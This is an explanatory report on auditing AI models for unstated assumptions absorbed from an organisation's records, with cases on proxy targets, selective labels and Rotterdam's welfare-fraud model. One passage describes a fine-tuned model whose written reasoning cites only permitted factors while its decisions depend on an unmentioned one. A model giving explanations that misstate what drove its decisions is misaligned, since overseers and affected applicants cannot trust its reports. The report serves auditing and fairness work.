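# Auditing AI Models for Unstated Assumptions Learned from an Organisation's Data

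## What an institutional assumption is and how a model can learn one

Organisations keep records of their decisions, such as which loans a bank approved or which complaints a regulator followed up. A machine-learning model trained on such records learns to decide similar cases in a similar way, or to write like the organisation's staff. The records also reflect beliefs and priorities that nobody wrote down as policy, and the model may learn those too. Auditing a model for unstated assumptions means finding out whether it has learned any and what they are.

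This report covers two kinds of model. A predictive model takes a table of facts about a case and returns a number or a category, such as the chance that a borrower will repay. A language model takes in text and produces text, and a company can adapt one to draft its letters, sort its cases or advise its staff.

### Stated policy and actual practice

Organisation theorists described this problem decades before AI models were trained on organisations' data. Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, in *Theory in Practice* (1974), distinguished a person's espoused theory, which is how they say they act, from their theory-in-use, which governs what they do. People are often unaware that the two differ. Edgar Schein, in *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (1985), placed "basic underlying assumptions" at the deepest level of an organisation's culture, below its visible habits and declared values. Members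 take these assumptions so much for granted that they rarely discuss them. Michael Polanyi's *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) describes a more benign version, in which people know more than they can put into words, as when someone recognises a face but cannot say how.

A later line of research treats such beliefs as something an organisation shares with its sector or society. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (Sarkar and Faik, 2026) applies this approach to organisations that build and deploy generative AI. It adopts a definition of an institutional logic as a historical pattern of symbols and practices, including assumptions, values and beliefs, through which people and organisations make sense of what they do. A logic includes which information, concerns and risks people put first. Sarkar and Faik also describe a "hijacked logic", in which an organisation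 uses the language of one set of values to persuade others but continues to make decisions by another. The gap Argyris and Schön describe can arise without any such strategy, though an organisation's records may look much the same in either case.

An institutional assumption is a belief or priority that shapes what an organisation decides or records but does not appear in its stated policy. For example, a benefits office may treat a missed appointment as a sign of bad faith, or a maintenance department may assume that one site always exaggerates its faults. An employee may act on such a belief every week and sincerely deny holding it.

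An institutional assumption is a fact about how an organisation behaves, so an outsider can check it. A cue is any piece of information about a case that may influence a decision, such as income, age or the site a report came from. A decision policy is the set of weights a decision-maker actually gives to the cues, regardless of what the decision-maker says about them. Statisticians can estimate a decision policy from past decisions.

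### Bias, unfairness and expertise

The nearest official concept is systemic bias. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as the result of "procedures and practices of particular institutions" that favour some social groups and disadvantage others. It is also called institutional or historical bias. It can arise without conscious prejudice, from a majority following existing rules or norms.

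Systemic bias and institutional assumptions only partly overlap. Systemic bias can result from a written rule, which is by definition not an unstated assumption. An institutional assumption, such as the maintenance department's distrust of one site, need not disadvantage any social group.

The word "bias" also has several meanings that are easily confused. In statistics, it is a systematic error that does not average out over many cases. The International Organization for Standardization's definition, which Schwartz and colleagues quote, is "the degree to which a reference value deviates from the truth". In US discrimination law, courts look for disparate treatment, where a decision treats a person less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, or disparate impact, where a neutral-looking policy disproportionately harms a protected group. Under federal employment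 guidelines, enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate for one group that is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact.

An audit for assumptions starts from a weaker notion than any of these, that some factor systematically influences decisions. An auditor can establish this influence without deciding whether it is unfair or mistaken. Those judgements need further evidence about how the cases turned out and who was harmed.

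Some of the influences will be sound expertise. An experienced claims handler may rightly look more closely at an invoice made up entirely of round numbers, even though no training course mentioned it. Schwartz and colleagues accept that bias "is not always a negative phenomenon". They describe mental shortcuts as adaptive because these shortcuts make complex judgements manageable, but say that the shortcuts can also lead people into error. An organisation that removed every unwritten influence from its model could easily make the model worse.

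### How a model learns from past decisions

A machine-learning model derives its rules from examples, rather than having a programmer write them. In the most common arrangement, each example pairs some inputs with a label, the answer that the training process treats as correct. The model contains adjustable numbers called parameters, from a handful in a simple statistical model to billions in a large language model. During training, the model makes a prediction, a formula called the loss measures how far the prediction is from the label, and an algorithm changes the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. This cycle repeats, often millions of times. No step in it checks why somebody chose a label or whether the choice was a good one.

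Organisational data means an organisation's past decisions, case records, documents and messages when used to train a model. The label in such data is often itself a decision, such as approve, refuse or escalate. Newly commissioned labels also depend on people's decisions, because somebody has to choose the labellers, write the guidelines and settle disagreements. Sarkar and Faik count all of these among the organisational decisions that shape a model.

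A hypothetical lender shows how a model can copy an unstated reason for decisions. The lender's written policy mentions only income and existing debt, but its loan officers also distrust applicants who have recently changed jobs, which no document mentions. Among 1,000 past applications with identical income and debt, the officers approved 250 of the 500 from people who had recently changed jobs and 400 of the 500 from people who had not.

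If a model receives only income and debt, the best it can do is predict a 65% chance of approval for everybody. Counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0, its average squared error is 0.65 × 0.35, or 0.2275. If the model also receives the date each applicant started their current job, it can predict 80% for the settled group and 50% for the job-changers. The error drops to the average of 0.8 × 0.2 and 0.5 × 0.5, which is 0.205. Training reduces this error, so the model learns to predict lower approval chances for job-changers even though nobody specified that rule.

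When a model predicts a decision *D* from the recorded facts *X*, the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the conditional mean, E[*D* | *X*]. If the officers' decisions depend on a cue that *X* contains, the best prediction of those decisions will normally depend on that cue too.

Deleting the column does not reliably solve the problem. Suppose the lender removes job dates but keeps the date on which each applicant moved to their current address. Of the 500 job-changers, 400 moved recently; of the 500 settled applicants, 100 did. The officers never looked at addresses, so within each group they approved movers and non-movers at the same rate. But across the whole file, the approval rate is 56% for recent movers and 74% for everyone else. The model now penalises people for moving house, which no officer did. An auditor who searched only for the officers' own habit would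 miss this penalty.

The 1,000 labels also contain no information about whether job-changers repay less often. The officers' distrust is useful knowledge missing from the manual if job-changers do repay less often, and a mistake if they do not. A model trained to imitate approvals copies the distrust either way.

Language models learn through the same cycle, except that the labels come from the text itself. Software divides the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each token from those before it. The loss for a token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token. Developers first train a model this way on a very large, general collection of text, then usually train it further to follow instructions. Fine-tuning continues training from a model's existing parameters on a smaller, more specific set of data. In an audit, the base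 model is the model as it was just before training on the organisation's data, whatever training it had already received.

A model can learn how an organisation makes decisions from its emails and chat messages, even though these have no column labelled "decision". For example, a firm's managers might answer complaints from large clients with an apology and complaints from small clients with a request for paperwork. The most likely next words in a reply then depend on the client's size, and a model fine-tuned on the correspondence will tend to reproduce that difference. It may do so even if nobody wrote that large clients matter more.

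Many language models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. Training can shape this written reasoning, or chain of thought, separately from the decision, so it may not be an accurate record of how the model reached that decision. The lender's refusal letters, for example, always give income or debt as the reason, because the policy allows no other reasons. A model fine-tuned on the complete files gets the lowest loss by reproducing both the decisions that depend on job changes and the explanations that never mention them. The model would then have learned the gap between espoused theory and theory-in-use, without anything like an intention to conceal it.

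### Three questions an audit can test

A model has absorbed an assumption from an organisation's data if the data changes its decisions accordingly. One way to check is a paired test, in which an auditor gives the model two versions of a case that differ in one factor and compares its decisions. An auditor of the lender's language model could vary only the job start date across several hundred applications and run every pair through both the fine-tuned model and the base model. If the base model approves the version with the earlier start date 10 percentage points more often, and the fine-tuned model 30 points more often, fine-tuning added 20 points to the gap. The other 10 were already in the base model, perhaps because general text contains so much advice about steady employment. An auditor who tested only the fine-tuned model would have wrongly attributed all 30 points to the lender's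 data. A predictive model trained from scratch on the lender's records has no base model, so the auditor has to compare it with a second model trained on altered records.

*Can the model recognise the assumption?* The test is whether the model, when asked, can state that it counts recent job changes against applicants, without seeing its own outputs. If it saw them, it could work out the pattern as any reader could, which would not be evidence that it had access to what it learned. A model that had never seen the lender's files might also guess the assumption, since distrust of job-changers is a familiar prejudice in lending. The auditor should therefore ask the base model the same question and look for a difference. A model's statement about how it decides or behaves is a self-report, and self-reports are often unreliable. The test does not apply to a predictive model that returns only a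 number.

*Can some method surface the assumption?* A method does this if it enables an auditor who did not know the assumption beforehand to name it, and a paired test then confirms it. The information can come from the model's own words, from statistics on its decisions or from its activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing an input. The method also has to be reasonably selective. If it returns 200 suspicions and one is right, the auditor still has to do most of the work of identifying the assumption.

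A model can pass the first of these tests and fail the second, which means it decides by a rule that it cannot state. An organisation that checks its model only by asking it about itself will miss this case.

### The trade in company archives

A company that fine-tunes a model on its own records can at least question its staff about them, but in 2026 a market emerged for selling such records to others. Forbes reported in April that firms which help failed start-ups close down were selling the start-ups' Slack messages and emails as training data. Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives* relays Forbes's figures for one such firm, SimpleClosure, which had handled nearly 100 deals in a year at $10,000 to $100,000 per company. SimpleClosure offers source code and, separately, "workspace data", which includes email, shared documents and internal process documents.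 By October its sales platform had handled more than 150 deals, according to MIT Technology Review reporting cited in Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026).

Buyers also want data from larger companies. Google bid $10 million to win the bankruptcy auction for the internal data of Spirit Airlines, which stopped flying in May 2026. The hiring platform Mercor had offered $7.5 million. *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (Bomey, 2026) lists about 100 million emails and 500 million Teams chats, along with audits, presentations and project documents. The sale excluded passenger profiles. *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX has discussed buying customer records from defunct start-ups to train its Grok models. Brokers have also begun approaching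 other companies. Their pitches mention one-time fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million, according to *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises WIRED's account.

Part of the demand comes from "reinforcement-learning gyms", simulated workplaces in which AI agents practise office tasks. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and reward instead of imitation, but it can still pass on an institutional assumption if the reward depends on doing a task the way the original company did it. How much this happens is unknown. MIT Technology Review noted that no company had released tests comparing training on real-world company data with the alternatives, even to show whether it produces better models.

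The public argument about these sales has been mostly about privacy. Wilkins (2026), in *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails*, describes a bill in Washington state that would restrict employers from using workers' messages to train their own or anyone else's models, and would prohibit the sale of even de-identified records. De-identification removes details that identify particular people, but it does not obviously remove patterns in whose requests got a quick answer or which warnings managers ignored.

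The sale of Spirit Airlines' data went through in November. *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google* (Smalley, 2026) sets out the terms, under which Google agreed to exclude employees' medical data, drug and alcohol test results, identification documents, and safety and disciplinary records. There are good reasons to protect workers in this way, but an airline's beliefs about risk and blame would be easiest to find in its safety and disciplinary files. Anyone auditing a model trained on the remaining data would have to look for those beliefs in ordinary correspondence, and could not ask the airline about them because it no longer exists.

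## Finding where an organisation's records carry its assumptions

An audit can begin before anyone trains a model, by working out how the organisation came to hold its records. People chose which cases to open and which facts to enter. The auditor needs to know whose cases were recorded, what staff measured, which outcomes they saw, and what they had already done about a case before its outcome occurred.

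The hypothetical lender's file has gaps of all these kinds. People whom a branch employee talked out of applying have no row. The file has a column for income but none for whether a relative would help with the payments. It shows repayment only for applicants who received a loan. Some borrowers repaid because an officer phoned them every month, and the file may not record the calls. A routine check for typing errors and duplicates would miss these gaps.

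Much of the most detailed evidence on such gaps comes from medicine, where researchers can often compare a record with a separate measurement of the patient's health. Lenders and benefits offices seldom have an equivalent measurement.

### Predicting a stand-in for what matters

Organisations rarely record exactly what they care about, so developers train models to predict a recorded quantity instead, called a proxy target. For example, a call centre that wants satisfied customers might predict which calls will be short. This assumes that the proxy reflects what the organisation cares about equally well for everybody.

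The best-known example is an algorithm that US health systems used to pick patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Healthcare Finance News identified Optum as the algorithm's maker. The health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest need for care, but the algorithm predicted which patients would cost the most.

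For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), a large academic hospital gave Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues access that outside researchers seldom get, to an algorithm's scores, the data behind them and the patients' later medical records. The sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically put forward anyone above the 97th percentile of risk and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

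The score was nearly unbiased by race as a forecast of spending. Black patients with the median score went on to cost $5,147 on average, and White patients with that score cost $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Tests for blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia also showed worse health among Black patients.

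Black and White patients with the same risk score had almost the same average costs the next year, so an auditor who checked the algorithm against its own target would have passed it. But at the same score, Black patients had clearly more chronic conditions on average. Both results held because Black patients generated $1,801 less spending a year than White patients with the same number of conditions. Everybody in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues looked to other explanations, including transport, competing demands from jobs and childcare, patients' distrust of the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients.

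To measure the gap, they simulated a correction. Wherever a White patient just above the cut-off was healthier than a Black patient just below it, they swapped the two, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The widely quoted 46.5% depends on the patients' actual health, which no model would have in advance.

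In a separate experiment, the researchers trained three new models that differed only in the label they were trained to predict. They used two thirds of the data for training and the remaining third for testing. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label used in training | Black patients in the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
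|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients but made the model moderately worse at finding expensive patients. The doctors who reviewed the scores had corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, and the share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had drawn patients at random from those with the same scores.

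The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same pattern. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with equal scores. Using a new label that combined health and cost reduced that excess to 7,758.

The choice of cost as the target was no secret, but it rested on an unstated belief that spending reflects need equally well for all patients. Much of the sector shared that belief. A Society of Actuaries review had judged ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost, so comparing the product with its competitors would not have exposed the problem. An auditor can look for a bad proxy before training by checking the proposed target against another measure of the real goal, group by group. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) reports that a metric called AEquity could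 select the least biased of the same three labels using data from only 1,024 patients. Such a test depends on the organisation having recorded a better alternative.

### Outcomes that staff have already changed

A model that predicts death can learn something dangerous if doctors had already acted on the patient's risk. This can happen even though death is about as direct an outcome as a hospital can record, and predicting it raises no obvious proxy problem.

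*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The plan was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home. Neural networks predicted most accurately, but another system, which produced readable if-then rules from the same kind of data, learned the rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

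Asthmatic patients with pneumonia really did die less often than average, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. Suppose that 20% of them would die if sent home and 8% die with intensive care, while 11% of other pneumonia patients die. The records contain only the 8% and the 11%, so a model that fits the records perfectly will rank asthmatic patients as the safer group. A hospital that used this model to decide whom to send home would withdraw the intensive care that kept their death rate at 8%.

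The records can be used to estimate P(death | asthma, care as given), but the hospital's decision depends on P(death | asthma, sent home). More records of the same kind would make the first estimate more precise without providing an estimate of the second.

The project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They knew several ways to correct it, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned to send them home. So the researchers chose logistic regression, a less accurate method that gives each cue one visible weight. It had learned the same asthma pattern, but they could correct it by changing asthma's weight.

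Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each. They used a type of model that is more flexible than logistic regression but still readable:

g(E[*y*]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here *y* is whether the patient died, and g converts the predicted probability into log odds, a scale on which contributions can be added. Each fⱼ is the contribution of one cue, such as age, and an auditor can draw it as a graph. Each fᵢⱼ is the joint contribution of two cues, and an auditor can draw it as a heat map. The model had 56 such terms, few enough for a doctor to review them all. It was also slightly more accurate than the alternatives. Given a random patient who died and a random patient who survived, it assigned the higher risk to the one who died about 86% of the time, compared with about 84% for logistic regression.

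The graph for asthma immediately showed the lower risk. The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also showed lower risk, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana explains in his abstract for a 2017 meeting, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, that the rule-learning system happened not to produce a rule about chest pain or heart disease. The old neural network had probably learned those patterns too.

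A readable model shows an auditor the pattern but not its cause. The researchers could only suspect that patients with chest pain had received earlier or more aggressive care, and they recommended investigating further before removing the term. The asthma graph looked wrong only because doctors already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. A claims manager who sees that one postcode lowers the predicted cost of a claim may have no such knowledge to check it against.

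Whether the pattern is a defect depends on how the organisation uses the model. Caruana's slides for a 2022 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, describe the unrepaired pneumonia model as correct for insurers, who want to forecast deaths under the care patients will get. The model needs repair before a hospital uses it to choose patients' care.

### Traces of how staff work

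The pneumonia records also contained another kind of pattern, created by how hospitals filled them in. Ninety-one per cent of patients had a heart rate of 0, and nobody had a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently entered 0 when a patient's heart rate seemed normal or they had not measured it. The model also gave a lower risk to patients with a 0 for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function. Caruana and colleagues inferred that doctors tended not to order the test for patients who looked healthy, which would make a missing result evidence of the doctor's opinion.

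Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how much information such opinions contain. They studied 272 common types of laboratory test, using the records of all 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals over one year in 2005–06. For each type, they compared how well the test result and the circumstances of the order predicted whether the patient would be alive three years later. The circumstances were the time of day, the day of the week and how often doctors repeated the test.

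For 233 of the 272 tests, whether a doctor had ordered the test was significantly associated with survival, regardless of the result. In 118 of the 174 tests where the two were compared, the timing of the order predicted survival more accurately than the result did. One likely reason is that doctors do not order a blood test at three in the morning unless they are already worried about the patient.

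This makes timing a useful cue, and Agniel and colleagues argued that researchers should model the process explicitly rather than discard timing. A model that uses the timing of tests relies indirectly on the doctors' judgement, so it may fail if the hospital changes its night staffing or starts ordering the same tests for everybody. Office records probably contain similar cues, such as how many times somebody reopened a file or whether a manager was copied into an email. A model that learned from them would partly be predicting what staff already thought.

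Preparing data for training can strengthen these patterns. For example, developers often apply the seemingly neutral rule of dropping cases with too few entries. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics and compared the healthiest class with the second-sickest of the standard classes then in use. The sicker patients had five times as many days with laboratory results and nearly seven times as many days with medication orders. Keeping only well-documented patients would therefore over-represent sicker ones.

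Newer, much larger models learn such traces too. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, which adapts the design of a language model to medical histories. It treats each diagnosis as a token and predicts which diagnosis will come next and when. The researchers trained it on data from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and it predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases.

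UK Biobank assembled its records from general practitioners, hospitals, disease and death registries and participants' own reports, but it did not have every source for every person. A hospital diagnosis in a participant's history means the study had some of that person's hospital records, so other hospital diagnoses are more likely to appear. Delphi-2M learned this pattern, and for diseases that only hospitals record, it predicted rates ten times higher on average for people who already had another hospital record. For septicaemia, a blood infection diagnosed in hospital in 93% of cases, the predicted rate was eight times higher.

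Part of that difference may be medically real, since people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker. Shmatko and colleagues accept this but conclude that some of the associations are artefacts of how UK Biobank assembled its data. They found a related problem with deaths. UK Biobank recruited living people, mostly aged 40 to 70, so its data contain no deaths before recruitment. Mortality then jumps from zero, and a model can wrongly attribute the jump to something that staff happened to record at the recruitment visit.

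Ordinary accuracy tests miss these artefacts because test data from the same source contain them too. The researchers also ran the unchanged model on records of 1.93 million people in Denmark. Its average score was 0.67, against 0.69 on later British data, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The small drop is good evidence that most of what Delphi-2M learned is about disease. But it does not show which individual predictions depend on the British filing system, so the researchers also had to break the predictions down by source.

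### Outcomes known only for the cases staff examined

Selective labels are outcomes that an organisation knows only for the cases it chose to act on or examine. A tax office knows who cheated among the people it audited, and a lender knows who defaulted among the people it lent to. These labels therefore depend partly on the organisation's beliefs about where to look.

Suppose a benefits office deals with two groups of 1,000 people each, and 4% of each group commit fraud. Its investigators believe group A needs more watching, so they randomly select 200 people from group A and 50 from group B to check. They detect every fraud among the people they check.

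| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who commit fraud | 40 | 40 |
| People investigated | 200 | 50 |
| Frauds recorded | 8 | 2 |
| Recorded frauds as a share of the whole group | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Recorded frauds as a share of those investigated | 4% | 4% |

If developers count everyone without a recorded fraud as honest, the model learns that group A is four times as fraudulent. The whole difference comes from the investigators' choice, because the recorded rate is a product of two quantities:

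P(recorded fraud | group) = P(investigated | group) × P(fraud | investigated, group)

The error can also sustain itself. If the office divides next year's 250 investigations in proportion to recorded fraud, it will again send 200 to group A and 50 to group B, and can expect to record 8 and 2 frauds again. If it uses the model to rank people and investigates from the top, all 250 investigations go to group A. The office can then expect to record 10 frauds there and none in group B, which its staff may well take as proof that the model works.

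Training only on the people the office investigated removes the false difference, because the fraud rate is then 4% in both groups. But it also leaves much less data. With two frauds in 50 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.5% to 14%.

The repair also works only because the investigators chose cases at random within each group. If they had picked group B's 50 cases from good tip-offs and found ten frauds, the rate among those investigated would be 20% in group B and still 4% in group A. A model trained on these cases would learn that fraud is five times as common in group B, although the true rates are equal. So an auditor needs to know how each case came to be investigated, and many case files do not record this.

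### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Rotterdam built a welfare model with help from the consultancy Accenture and trained it only on cases that had been investigated. Lighthouse Reports (2023), a non-profit newsroom, analysed the model with WIRED. From 2017 to 2021, the city used it to give each of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients a risk score between 0 and 1, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers each year. Some had to show bank statements, and investigators visited others at home, reportedly counting the toothbrushes.

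Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* describes how the journalists obtained the source code and eventually the model. The city refused to release the training data, but it sent a web file with charts of each variable, and the file's code turned out to contain the real records without names.

The training records covered people the city had already investigated and labelled whether each had broken the rules. The label did not separate deliberate fraud from honest mistakes, so it was a doubtful proxy for fraud. Some people entered the data through random checks and others through anonymous tips or "theme" investigations, which could cover a group such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. The city retrained the model every year on data that included the model's own selections.

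About half the people in the training data had a breach on record, compared with about 21% in a random sample of recipients. Young people were especially underrepresented, with 52 people under 27 where a representative set would have had about 880. Age was still the most influential variable, almost three times as important as the next, and younger people got higher scores. If many of those 52 came from a theme investigation or from tips, the model could have learned a pattern that resulted from how the city chose them and applied it to every young person on welfare. The journalists could not check this because they did not know how the city had selected each person.

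The model used 315 variables, including age, gender, neighbourhood, about 20 measures of language and caseworkers' subjective assessments, some of which concerned people's physical appearance. Several variables partly reflected office routine. Many people had the code 0 for their spoken language. The city admitted that it did not know what the code meant, yet people with that code were over-represented among the high scores. Caseworkers were also less likely to have written comments in fields such as "attitude" for people with weak Dutch. In one profile the journalists tested, the missing comments slightly raised the score.

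Lighthouse Reports ran a paired test on the whole dataset to find out how a variable affected the model's scores. For gender, the journalists made two copies of the dataset, set everyone to male in one and female in the other, and scored both. They counted a person as flagged if the score fell in the range of the top 10%.

- With everything else unchanged, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged.
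- Setting everybody's Dutch to poor made people about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as setting it to good.
- Parents were over-represented among the high scorers by a factor of 1.7. When the test changed only whether a person had a child, the factor was 1.09, so most of the gap came from other things that parents had in common.
- A profile combining the traits of a migrant and a struggling mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as a profile with the opposite traits.

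The journalists never received the labels, so they could not compare the model's scores with the breaches that investigators found, or tell whether it was wrong about any group. But the evidence suggests that its overall accuracy was poor. The city's own evaluation found it only 50% better than choosing people at random, and Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the results, called it "essentially random guessing".

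Rotterdam accepted the general findings of bias and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. It had changed the model's variables four times before suspending it in 2021, and had come to regard the Dutch-language variables as an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. It said that no such model could be entirely free of bias. It defended the aim of the checks, which was to notice changes in people's circumstances before they had to repay large sums.

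The city could have found some of this sooner. Its code included a script to test whether the model over-selected people by gender, age, district or relationship status. The city said it had never run the script, a detail repeated in Lighthouse Reports' article about another Dutch city, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that even this test was not strictly necessary, because anyone who had studied the categories in the records and the history of the Dutch welfare system behind them could have identified the biases before the city switched the model on. That seems right for the language variables, which the city's Court of Audit had singled out as a possible source of discrimination. It is less clear that reading the categories would have revealed the 52 young people,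 since finding them required a count.

### What to ask staff, and what the records cannot show

*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022) suggests that developers ask whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. This is a good question, but staff who already assume the target is appropriate will sincerely answer yes. Auditors will probably learn more by asking about particular cases and habits, and by asking the people who enter the data as well as their managers.

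- Who comes to you for help or a decision and never gets a file?
- How did this particular case come to your attention? Would the file look different if it had come from a random check, a tip or an earlier model?
- Who fills in the field that the model will predict, and does anything happen to them if the number is high?
- Can you think of two people with the same value in that field whose real situations were very different?
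- Which cases do you treat specially as soon as you see them, and where do you write that down?
- What does a blank mean here? What about a zero, or "other"?
- Which boxes do you fill in only when you are worried?
- When did the form, the software or your targets last change?

The auditor has to check staff's answers against the data, because staff may misremember or, out of caution, describe the official procedure instead of what they do. If a caseworker says that the "attitude" box is for difficult clients, the auditor can check how often staff fill it in and for which clients.

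Some questions cannot be answered from an organisation's records. The lender's file, for example, cannot show whether refused applicants would have repaid. To find out, the organisation has to act differently in some cases, for instance by investigating a random sample. Rotterdam did this for part of its caseload, and the 21% breach rate came from that sample. In medicine, acting differently to collect data is often unethical. For example, doctors cannot ethically withhold intensive care from asthmatic patients to improve a dataset.

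Records are also not proof of their own accuracy. In *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records*, Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues (2011) compared automatic extraction of pneumonia cases with a carefully checked set. The results were close overall, but errors in a minority of cases substantially changed the death rate, and finding those errors took a manual review. Narrowing the selection improved the result, though they warned that the narrower group might have its own biases, which would be hard to estimate.

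The records also omit cues that staff noticed but never entered, such as an applicant's accent or a supplier's reputation. Statistical estimates of how much weight staff gave each recorded cue will miss the influence of these unrecorded cues or attribute it to a recorded fact that correlates with them.

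## Recovering the decision rule an organisation actually followed

Policy capturing estimates a decision policy from past decisions. An auditor describes each case as a list of cues, regresses the decisions on those cues, and uses the resulting weights to estimate how much each cue mattered. Psychologists developed the method to study experts such as doctors and admissions officers. An auditor can apply it to both the organisation's records and a trained model's answers to the same cases, then compare the two policies.

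### Turning case files into weights

The procedure has five steps.

1. Choose a set of comparable decisions. If the rules changed halfway through the period, the regression will return an average of two policies.
2. List the cues and code them for every case. The list should include everything the written policy mentions and anything else staff could see in the file. If the files are text, a person or a language model has to read each one and record, for example, whether the applicant had a lawyer.
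3. Regress the decisions on the cues. For yes-or-no decisions the usual choice is logistic regression. Auditors normally rescale the cues first so that they all vary by similar amounts, because otherwise the weight for one euro of income looks tiny beside the weight for one year of employment.
4. Test the weights on cases left out of the regression. If they cannot predict those decisions, there is little point in interpreting them.
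5. Compare the weights with the written policy. A large weight on a cue that the policy never mentions may be an institutional assumption. A weight near zero on a cue that the policy requires also matters, since staff may be ignoring a rule.

Suppose the hypothetical lender's file does include job dates. The table gives the weights an auditor might find for the lender's loan officers and for an off-the-shelf language model the lender is considering.

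| Cue | Written policy | Officers' weight | Model's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income | In favour | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Lower existing debt | In favour | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Recent job change | Not mentioned | −0.5 | 0 |

The officers give job changes almost as much weight as income. The auditor cannot determine from the regression whether any officer consciously thinks about job changes. The psychologist Paul Hoffman called such models "paramorphic", meaning that they reproduce a person's judgements without describing the mental process behind them.

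Estimating the weights also requires plenty of data. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979) advises having 15 or 20 cases for every cue. With fewer, regression weights may predict new cases less well than equal weights.

### The lens model

The theory behind policy capturing comes from Egon Brunswik, a psychologist who studied perception. A loan officer cannot observe whether an applicant will repay, and has to judge it through cues, much as an eye sees an object through a lens. The lens model represents the judgement *J* as a weighted sum of the cues *C*:

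J = β₀ + Σ βᵢCᵢ

An auditor can also use the same cues to predict the actual outcome, which gives a second set of weights. The first set is the decision policy, and the second measures how informative each cue is about the outcome, which Brunswik called its ecological validity. The officers' distrust of job-changers appears in the first set. The auditor needs the second set to tell whether that distrust is expertise or a mistake, and can estimate it only if the lender knows who repaid.

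Goldberg (1970) used this framework in *Man Versus Model of Man* to test whether a captured policy could replace the person it came from. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had used personality-test scores to rate how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg regressed each psychologist's ratings on the 11 test scores and used the resulting formula to rate the patients again. Although the regressions used no information about the patients' actual diagnoses, 86% of the formulas matched the diagnoses better than the psychologists they were modelled on. When Goldberg fitted the formulas on a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the formulas were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

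The gains were small. The average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.31 for the formulas and 0.28 for the psychologists. An equation that splits a judge's accuracy into parts explains the difference:

rₐ = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

Here rₐ is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the truth. Rₑ measures how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the truth, and Rₛ measures how well such a sum predicts the judge's ratings. G is the correlation between those two weighted sums, and C captures any skill that a weighted sum misses. The formula that predicts the judge's ratings has an accuracy of G·Rₑ, because it predicts its own output perfectly and so its Rₛ is 1.

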